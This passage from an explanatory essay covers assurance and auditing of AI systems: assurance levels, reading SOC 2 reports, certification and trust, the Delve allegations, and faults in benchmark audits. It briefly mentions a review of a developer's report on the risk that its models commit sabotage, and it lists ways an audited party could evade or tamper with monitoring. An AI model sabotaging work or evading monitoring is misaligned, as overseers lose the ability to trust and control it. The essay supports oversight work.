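Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, designed an assurance framework that grades process and outcome separately. The assessor identifies the people in six roles, from leaders and developers to the communities the system affects, and interviews them about each stage of the system's life. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents. A grid describes four levels of practice for each topic, from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading".

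One topic is whether the system suits the organisation's existing work. The process grade depends on whether the team studied how people do the task today and got approval for any changes. The outcome grade depends on whether the system fits in. Because the two are graded separately, the wear-and-tear mistake could lead to a high process grade and a low outcome grade. The final report gives the whole system one of four ratings, the lowest of which means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

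The researchers tried the framework on two real systems, interviewing four people about a tool that labelled business documents at a large private firm and seven about a tool for allocating housing at a public agency. At the firm, managers had pushed for the project partly to show that they were doing something with AI. The team had not consulted the intended users properly at the start, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The firm had abandoned the tool by the time of the assessment. At the agency, one user wanted to know how the model affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that system, so some knowledge of the early decisions had been lost.

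These findings are useful, and a review of access rights would probably have missed them. But the researchers collected no outcome data in either pilot, such as measurements of the models' performance, so they tested only the process half of the framework. They also applied it themselves and did not compare it with another method. After a ten-minute presentation, two experts from large financial companies thought it would work well. Kim and colleagues call the testing early and say that a true test of effectiveness would require following randomly assigned organisations over several years to see whether their AI systems improve.

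### AI Assurance Levels

How much an auditor can conclude also depends on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI developers. An important aim is to rule out what it calls abstraction errors, in which someone draws a conclusion about the whole from examining a part, such as judging a company's overall risk by testing one model.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | Example of a permitted conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
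|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Use of several versions of one system with safety filters on and off, some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Practice that differs from the documents, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Also some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
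| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Also all models and training data, with the right to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even if it tried to evade them | Entirely new ways of cheating, unknown flaws in cryptography |

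At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without verifying them. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and checks that the tested model is the one customers get. Audits at both levels can find mistakes and carelessness, but are unlikely to expose a company that deliberately deceives them. The scheme addresses deception only from AAL-3, where someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor.

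In January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. The proposal recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. The costs are also loose estimates.

Gomez and colleagues would give much of the work to a developer's internal audit department, which can see sensitive material without sending it outside. *Frontier AI Auditing* regards such departments as too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance alone. The positions overlap, because Gomez and colleagues think the best balance is an internal team that brings in outside specialists. However, outside reviewers don't always get deep access. When the evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the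 company's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence.

An audit's level shows how far the auditor looked beyond the company's own statements, but its scope determines what the conclusion covers. If the supplier of the invented insurer's model had an AAL-3 audit of its security, the bank could rule out many hidden problems at the supplier but would still know nothing about deductions for old lamps.

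### How far a clean report should move a reader

The value of a clean report depends on how often the auditor gives one to a bad system. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 70% chance that the hypothetical insurer's controls are adequate. The auditor issues clean reports for 95% of systems with adequate controls and 40% of those without. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the controls are adequate after a clean report is

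(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40) ≈ 0.85

The report should therefore raise the bank's belief from 70% to about 85%. Other auditors would give other results.

| Auditor | Clean reports for adequate controls | Clean reports for inadequate controls | Belief after a clean report | Belief after an adverse report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 10% | 96% | 11% |
| As in the example | 95% | 40% | 85% | 16% |
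| Lax | 99% | 90% | 72% | 19% |
| Rubber stamp | 100% | 100% | 70% | Never issues one |

A report from an auditor who passes everyone contains no information, so the bank's belief should stay at 70%. An adverse report from the auditor in the example lowers that belief by 54 percentage points, while a clean one raises it by only 15.

The bank can't look up how often the auditor passes clients with inadequate controls (40% in the example), but it can ask what share of the auditor's reports are clean. If 70% of clients had adequate controls, the auditor in the example would issue clean reports to 78.5% of all clients. An auditor who passes 99% of clients either has unusually good clients or misses many inadequate controls.

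A second clean report from an equally good auditor would raise the bank's belief to about 93%, but only if that auditor's mistakes were independent of the first auditor's. If both auditors relied on the same documents and interviews, the second report adds much less. The bank should not count an ISO certificate and a SOC 2 report as separate evidence when they rest on the same work.

All these figures concern the controls. If 80% of systems with adequate controls make sound decisions, and 50% of those without do, the bank should be 71% confident in the assistant's decisions before the report (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5). After a clean report from the auditor in the example, that confidence should rise by only four points, to about 75%, even though the bank's confidence in the controls rises by 15.

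Suppose the auditor also tests a sample of payments, and that 90% of sound systems pass this test, as do 10% of unsound ones. If the assistant passes, the bank's confidence in its decisions rises from 75% to 96.5%. Without the control report, the same test would have raised it to 95.7%, so on these invented figures the report adds only 0.8 percentage points on the day of the test. The report matters more afterwards, because the bank needs some reason to think that the assistant will not change.

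### Whether certification changes people's trust

Accountants hope that assurance will make people trust AI more. *CPA Canada, AICPA Report Highlights Importance of Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Sibayan, 2025) describes a report by two accounting bodies, whose members would sell this service, which said accountants could have a "profound impact" on closing that gap. The UK government aims for "justified trust", which requires a system to be trustworthy as well as trusted. Experimental results are mixed on whether certification achieves either.

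In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about imagined uses of AI, such as route planning and hiring. They used a real Swiss label for digital services, which an organisation earns by passing an audit against 35 criteria. The label increased people's trust and their willingness to use the AI, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, it eased worries about privacy more than worries about the AI's performance. Because the systems were imaginary, the study could not test whether people trusted better systems more.

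Later results were weaker. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust*, found that seals generally had no effect, although people who trusted the issuer did trust the AI more. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. Each participant got one of four advisers: an AI with no quality assurance, a certified AI, an AI with a mathematical proof that it respected clients' preferences, or a certified human. Average trust in the three AI advisers was 3.16, 3.06 and 3.04 on a five-point scale. Participants gave them about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000, and chance could explain those differences. People who read about the proof felt they understood the adviser better, but did not trust it more. Learning whether the investment had made or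 lost money changed trust substantially.

The kind of certificate may affect how much people trust an AI system. Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) report in *How to Certify AI* that people considering high-risk uses put more trust in a certificate for the AI application itself than in one for its development process or the company's management system. For low-risk uses, certificates for the management system increased trust the most. Self-certification made almost no difference in either case.

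A more recent experiment varied the AI's actual reliability. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, they rated their trust in certified systems at 3.53 and in uncertified ones at 3.19, and they were slightly less vigilant with the certified ones. After use, their trust depended mainly on how well the system had worked. A system that performed badly disappointed people more if it was certified, which reduced their trust further. But certification also helped people follow an unreliable system's advice when it was correct.

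Initial trust in that study did not vary with quality, because people gave it before they had seen the system work. The invented insurer's customers may claim only once in ten years, so they too have little experience to learn from. They may also misunderstand what an auditor checked. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, a seal for online shops that covered business and security practices. Shoppers took the seal as a sign that the products were good. Customers who infer correct decisions from working controls would be making much the same leap.

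People choose AI systems better when they have a figure to compare. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had participants do short tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, either alone or by delegating to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. When participants had no information about quality, they delegated too little if few systems were bad and too much if many were. When they could see each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, they avoided most of the bad ones. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though it shrank when bad systems dominated the market.

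Even participants who could see both measures delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% of what they could have earned by delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues tested disclosure rather than audits, and their participants did not have to question whether the figures were true. For the invented bank, the most useful page of an audit report may therefore be one that gives the assistant's error rate on a random sample of payments, signed by the auditor.

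## What audit reports leave out and when they cannot be relied on

The bank in the invented example can get some idea of how much the auditor checked by reading the audit report beyond the opinion at the front. A clean opinion covers only certain systems, dates and suppliers.

### Reading a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 report usually has five parts, and the auditor writes only some of them.

| Part | Who writes it | What a reader should check |
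|---|---|---|
| Opinion | The auditor | Whether it is clean or qualified, Type 1 or Type 2, and for which dates |
| Management's assertion | The company | Whether it covers the same system and dates |
| System description | The company | Whether it includes the AI system and identifies the model |
| Controls, tests and results | The company lists the controls, and the auditor writes the tests and results | Methods, sample sizes, exceptions, and controls that the auditor could not test |
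| Other information | The company | Nothing here counts as audited, because the opinion does not cover it |

An audit report leaves out any system that its system description doesn't cover. Suppose the invented insurer's description covers the web form, the claims archive and the payment system, but not the claims assistant, which went live after the insurer and the auditor had agreed the scope. The bank then receives a clean opinion but learns nothing about the claims assistant, which is the system it was worried about.

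For suppliers, most companies use the "carve-out" method, in which the auditor leaves out the suppliers' controls and the company lists the controls it assumes each supplier has. For the claims assistant, the excluded suppliers would probably include the model's developer and the company that hosts the policy library. The bank then needs those suppliers' reports too. If the developer's audit year ends in June and the insurer's in December, the developer's latest report covers only the first half of the insurer's year. Under the rarer "inclusive" method, the auditor also tests the supplier's controls, but only if the supplier cooperates.

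The company also lists controls that its customers have to run. For example, some bank employees may have logins to the insurer's portal, and the insurer can close an account promptly only if the bank reports that the employee has left. If the bank ignores this list, a control that passed the audit may not work for the bank's accounts.

In the test results, a reader should look at how the auditor tested each control, how many items were sampled, and how the company responded to any exceptions. Two exceptions among 25 changes are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true exception rate of up to about 23%. Software that now blocks unapproved changes is a better response than a reminder to staff.

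Some controls operate only after a particular event. If an insurer had no outage during the audit period, its fallback procedure never ran, and the auditor may write "no exceptions noted" next to a control that nobody tested. A bank relying on the report should count such controls separately from those that passed.

### Two clean reports from different audits

Suppose the bank is comparing two invented vendors of AI assistants, each with a clean Type 2 report.

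| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Security | Security, confidentiality and processing integrity |
| Period | Three months | Twelve months |
| Control over changes | A second person approves changes to program code | A second person approves changes to code, standing instructions and model version |
| Detection of problems | Antivirus software, alerts about failed logins | The same, plus drift alarms and a weekly review of sampled answers |
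| Tests of prompt injection | None | Quarterly, with a record of repairs |
| Opinion | Clean | Clean |

Both results are possible because the current SOC 2 criteria set general aims, such as authorising changes and detecting unusual activity, and each company specifies the controls it uses to meet them. The auditor has to judge whether those controls are sufficient, but no criterion mentions prompts, training data or models. Vendor A's auditor could therefore follow the rules without ever looking at the model. A buyer whose checklist asks only whether a vendor has a SOC 2 report would rate the two vendors equally.

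The AICPA's October 2026 draft revision of the SOC 2 criteria contains new "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, training data, and disclosure of AI-generated outputs and automated decisions (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The draft would also merge overlapping criteria, remove some and add requirements in neglected areas. In November, the AICPA released a draft of new description criteria, the rules for what a company must disclose about its system.

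Under the current criteria, points of focus are examples for companies and auditors to consider, and a company doesn't have to satisfy each one. If that stays the same, Vendor A's auditor will have to consider data poisoning, but Vendor A could still argue that it doesn't need a separate control against it. The new points would at least give buyers a standard list of questions.

Comments on the October draft are open until 15 January 2027. Umesh reports that if the AICPA approves the draft, the criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. An audit covering the twelve months from that date would not produce a report until about the start of 2029.

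### AIUC-1 and its owner

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a start-up that also arranges insurance against agents' failures. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Certification combines a review of the company's controls with technical tests of the agent at least every quarter. The AICPA and AIUC are piloting a joint certification.

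For Vendor A, AIUC-1 would close the most obvious gap, because it would require someone to attack the agent and record what happened. Quarterly tests also suit models that change without notice better than yearly ones do, but a change at a random time would still go untested for about six weeks on average.

The main reason for caution is that AIUC gains commercially when more companies adopt its standard, and a standard that many applicants fail will spread slowly. A public standards body has less to gain from easy requirements, although companies influence such bodies too. The argument for AIUC's model is that an insurer that covers badly tested agents will pay more claims, which gives it an incentive to require rigorous testing. This incentive is weaker if the company that sets the requirements mostly earns fees while other insurers pay the claims.

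Even an insurer that bears every loss has reason to care only about failures that lead to a payout. In the invented example, the assistant underpaid 800 customers a day for old lamps and similar items, but few complained, so an insurer covering the assistant's mistakes might never have received a claim.

### The allegations against Delve

These reports are useful only if the auditor did the tests. In 2026, a dispute over the start-up Delve raised doubts about hundreds of them. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. Two students who had left MIT founded it in 2023, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper.

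In late December 2025, clients learned that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports had been open to the public. Delve's chief executive confirmed the leak in an email, blamed human error and insisted that the audit reports were valid. In March 2026, a former client using the pseudonym DeepDelver analysed the leaked files in *Delve* (2026) and accused the company of writing auditors' conclusions and supplying false evidence. Delve rejected the accusations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*.

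| Allegation | DeepDelver's evidence | Delve's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The reports come from one template | The same sentence about security software appears in 493 of 494 SOC 2 drafts | Clients adopt standard sets of controls, so shared wording is normal, and auditors provide the templates |
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions | Drafts without a company description already contained test results and an opinion | Clients get a draft to edit, then licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final report |
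| Delve supplied false evidence | Clients could adopt ready-made minutes of board meetings | Such documents are starting points that clients must review and change |
| Auditors signed without checking | Over 99% of clients in six months used one of two audit firms | The firms are independent and accredited, and clients can choose their own |

The figure of 493 out of 494 counts drafts that share one particular sentence and does not measure how similar they are otherwise. Standard wording, which is Delve's explanation, could account for it.

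Of the 494 drafts, 259 were for Type 2 reports, in which the auditor has to test whether controls worked over a period. According to DeepDelver, all 259 stated that four controls could not be tested because the relevant event had never occurred. One of these events was the departure of a customer, after which the company should delete the customer's data. Even if 99% of companies lost no customers during the audit period, which is a generous assumption, the chance that none of the 259 lost one would be only about 7% (0.99^259). At 95%, it would be less than one in 500,000. The 259 drafts also had the same word missing from the conclusion about security incidents. A template is a much more likely explanation than coincidence.

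But these were drafts, and an auditor could in principle have replaced the standard results before signing. To settle the question, someone would have to compare the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' own test records. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve marked security checks as passed for employees who had not done them, and Delve's reply does not address this allegation. DeepDelver is anonymous, had a bad experience as a customer, and admits that the company where they worked knowingly adopted inaccurate policies.

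Several later events hurt Delve but do not prove fraud. In April, its chief operating officer confirmed that the company had parted ways with the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. Delve's founder denied the allegations but offered all customers free retesting and re-audits, Digital Today reported. Inc. reported that clients including Lovable and Wispr Flow were moving to competitors. No court or regulator appears to have published a ruling or finding on whether Delve or its auditors falsified reports.

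### LiteLLM's certificates

LiteLLM, a program that companies use to send requests to many language models, was one of the products with certificates obtained through Delve. Digital Today, citing TechCrunch, reported that LiteLLM's developer had hired Delve for two security certifications.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The code ran whenever Python started, stole credentials and installed a backdoor. PyPI blocked the versions after about 40 minutes, according to *Best LiteLLM Alternatives in 2026* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor WSO2. LiteLLM is usually downloaded three million times a day, or about 83,000 times in 40 minutes, though many of those downloads would be of older, clean versions.

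Although the two events came within days of each other, the attack does not prove that LiteLLM's certificates were unsound, and an unsound certificate would not by itself have let the attackers in. Even a thorough SOC 2 audit would have caught the weakness only if the auditor had tested whether one stolen key was enough to publish a new version, and LiteLLM's developer might not have listed that as a control.

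The Delve allegations made the certificates poor evidence, because a customer could no longer tell whether an independent auditor had checked anything. Dholakia's *LiteLLM + Vanta*, which does not mention Delve, announces that the developer is repeating its SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 audits with the help of Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and is looking for independent auditors.

A worthless report can also affect audits of other companies. Suppose the invented insurer used software like LiteLLM, and one of its controls was to review every supplier's SOC 2 report once a year. The insurer's auditor would check that someone had done the review, find a signed form and record no exception. The bank would then have a report on the insurer that relied partly on the supplier's worthless report, even though the insurer's auditor was honest and had done the audit properly.

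A lawsuit may test who is responsible in such a chain. ComplianceHub.Wiki lists a case against Delve, LiteLLM's developer Berrie AI, and Mercor, which hires people to train AI and suffered a data breach. The claims in the complaint, like those in DeepDelver's analysis, are allegations.

### Who pays and who reads

The audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor, while its customers bear much of the risk if the report is wrong. ComplianceHub.Wiki regards this as a structural problem throughout the certification industry. An auditor who finds many exceptions delays the client's sales and may lose the client. The client's customers might stop trusting an auditor who finds too few, but only if they notice that exceptions were missed.

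In DeepDelver's experience, quite a few large customers ticked a box without opening the report. Others asked for proof, such as the results of a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. DeepDelver's employer had never had one done and lost several deals. This is one company's experience, but it suggests that a false report can lose a company sales even if only a few customers check carefully.

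Speed and price also matter to companies that see an audit mainly as a condition for making a sale. DeepDelver describes a sales pitch that promised compliance after 10 hours of work instead of hundreds. Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then accepted $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Spending the whole $6,000 on the penetration test would have paid the testers $30 an hour and left nothing for either audit. A low price is a reason to ask how many hours the auditor worked and what the auditor personally tested, but it isn't proof of a bad audit, because software can make evidence much cheaper to collect.

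*SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) argues that the scandal revealed how weak the chain of trust behind SOC 2 is. One way to strengthen it is to prevent the people who help a company prepare for an audit from also choosing the auditor. Digital Today reported that LiteLLM's chief technology officer said the company would choose its own auditor this time. The bank in the example could go further by choosing the insurer's auditor itself, or by calling the auditor to confirm that the report is genuine and ask who wrote the test results.

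### Checks on the auditors

US accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports generally have to undergo a peer review every three years, in which another firm inspects a sample of their work. This can catch careless auditors, but slowly, since a firm that signed 100 reports a month could issue 3,600 between reviews. The reviewer also needs enough technical knowledge to notice if an auditor of an AI vendor never examined the model.

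An official accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), checks whether organisations that issue certificates are competent and impartial. AI assurance is largely outside this system. The law firm Burges Salmon noted in its summary of the UK government's plans that existing certifications for AI assurance had no UKAS accreditation. Accreditors also need a standard to judge against, and ISMS.online points out that there are few suitable ones for AI.

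In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and valued their contribution to the economy at £1.01 billion in 2024. It thought this could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption were lowered. Independent assessors made up a relatively small part of the market.

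The accountants' institute ICAEW (2025) reports that the UK government considered three ways to ensure the quality of assurance, including a professional certificate or register for individual practitioners and UKAS accreditation for assurance companies. The government did not impose any of them. Instead, it promised a consortium to prepare for a future profession, a skills framework, and a fund for new assurance methods.

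The consortium started work in 2026 with support from DSIT. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it. In its first year, it is to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills each assurance role requires, and map the information assessors need, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). The government that published the roadmap has since left office. A British company that wants to hire an AI auditor still has no official register to consult.

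### Models and suppliers that auditors can't reach

An honest and competent auditor may still lack access. The invented insurer can open its own logs and settings to the auditor, but not its model supplier's. Unless the contract gives the insurer a right to audit the supplier, the auditor can test the model only from outside, by sending it claims and examining the answers. These tests can reveal wrong decisions, but they can't show who at the supplier can read the claims or how the supplier tests a new version.

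*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing leading models before their release, but has no legal power to demand access and relies on the developers' goodwill. A private auditor working for one small customer has less to offer a developer in return for access.

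According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), the UK consortium will consider technical ways to give auditors access, or official guidelines on sharing information. A supplier has good reasons to refuse unlimited access, which could compromise its security and its other customers' data. It could instead let one trusted auditor examine its systems on behalf of many customers. This would help the insurer only if that auditor tested the service the insurer uses. Without such access, the insurer's auditor should state in the report that nobody tested the supplier's controls.

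### Five ways a benchmark audit can mislead

When auditors can't inspect a model, they often rely on its benchmark scores, its results on standard sets of test questions. Someone may have audited the benchmark too, for example by editing the questions and checking how the scores change. Rewording a question shouldn't affect the scores, but changing the point it tests usually should.

*Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) applied this method to five safety benchmarks and two small open-weight models, with 200 questions per benchmark. The researchers' own software produced plausible but wrong numbers in five ways.

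| Fault | What happened | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The edits never reached the model | On two benchmarks, all the changes to answer labels were missing from the text that the program scored | The model seems unaffected by the changes |
| The program could not read the answers | It recognised only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong | Changes in the format of answers look like changes in ability |
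| The scoring did not match the benchmark | It treated the more stereotyped of two sentences as the correct one | A score of 0.99 looks like excellent fairness but means the opposite |
| The margin of error was wrong | The calculation treated original and edited versions of a question as unrelated | Readers can't tell how certain the result is |
| One measure had two meanings | A model's answers stayed the same when the people in a question changed | The benchmark may be broken, or the model may be fair |

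The researchers introduced another scoring fault while fixing an earlier one. The program looked only at the 50 most likely next tokens, which often included neither of the two permitted answers. It then defaulted to the most common category, so rewording a question appeared to have no effect. The fault was not visible in the final numbers, and the researchers found it only when they examined the probabilities behind individual scores.

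Li and colleagues then proposed six checks, including whether the edits reach the scoring program, whether the model does better than chance, and whether someone has tested every repair. Of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, three were unsuitable for the method, three relied on scoring that nobody had validated, two failed a numerical check and two counted as exploratory. None could count as confirmed, because the researchers had not yet fully implemented all six checks. The study covers only their own software and two small models, so it can't show how common such faults are in commercial audits.

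The same thing could easily happen to the invented insurer's auditor. Suppose the auditor changes the spelling in 200 saved claims to see whether it affects the assistant's decisions, but the test program keeps sending the model the original claims. Few decisions change, and the auditor reports that spelling has little effect. The auditor can catch this error by printing the exact text the model received for a few claims, and by adding edits that should change the decision, such as replacing a burst pipe with a flood.

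Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a log of every fault they found in their own tests, with the wrong figure, the fix and the corrected figure. Software for this kind of test is seldom right the first time, so the bank should be more suspicious of a complicated set of model tests with no reported faults than of one with a list of them, even though an auditor may worry that the list looks careless.
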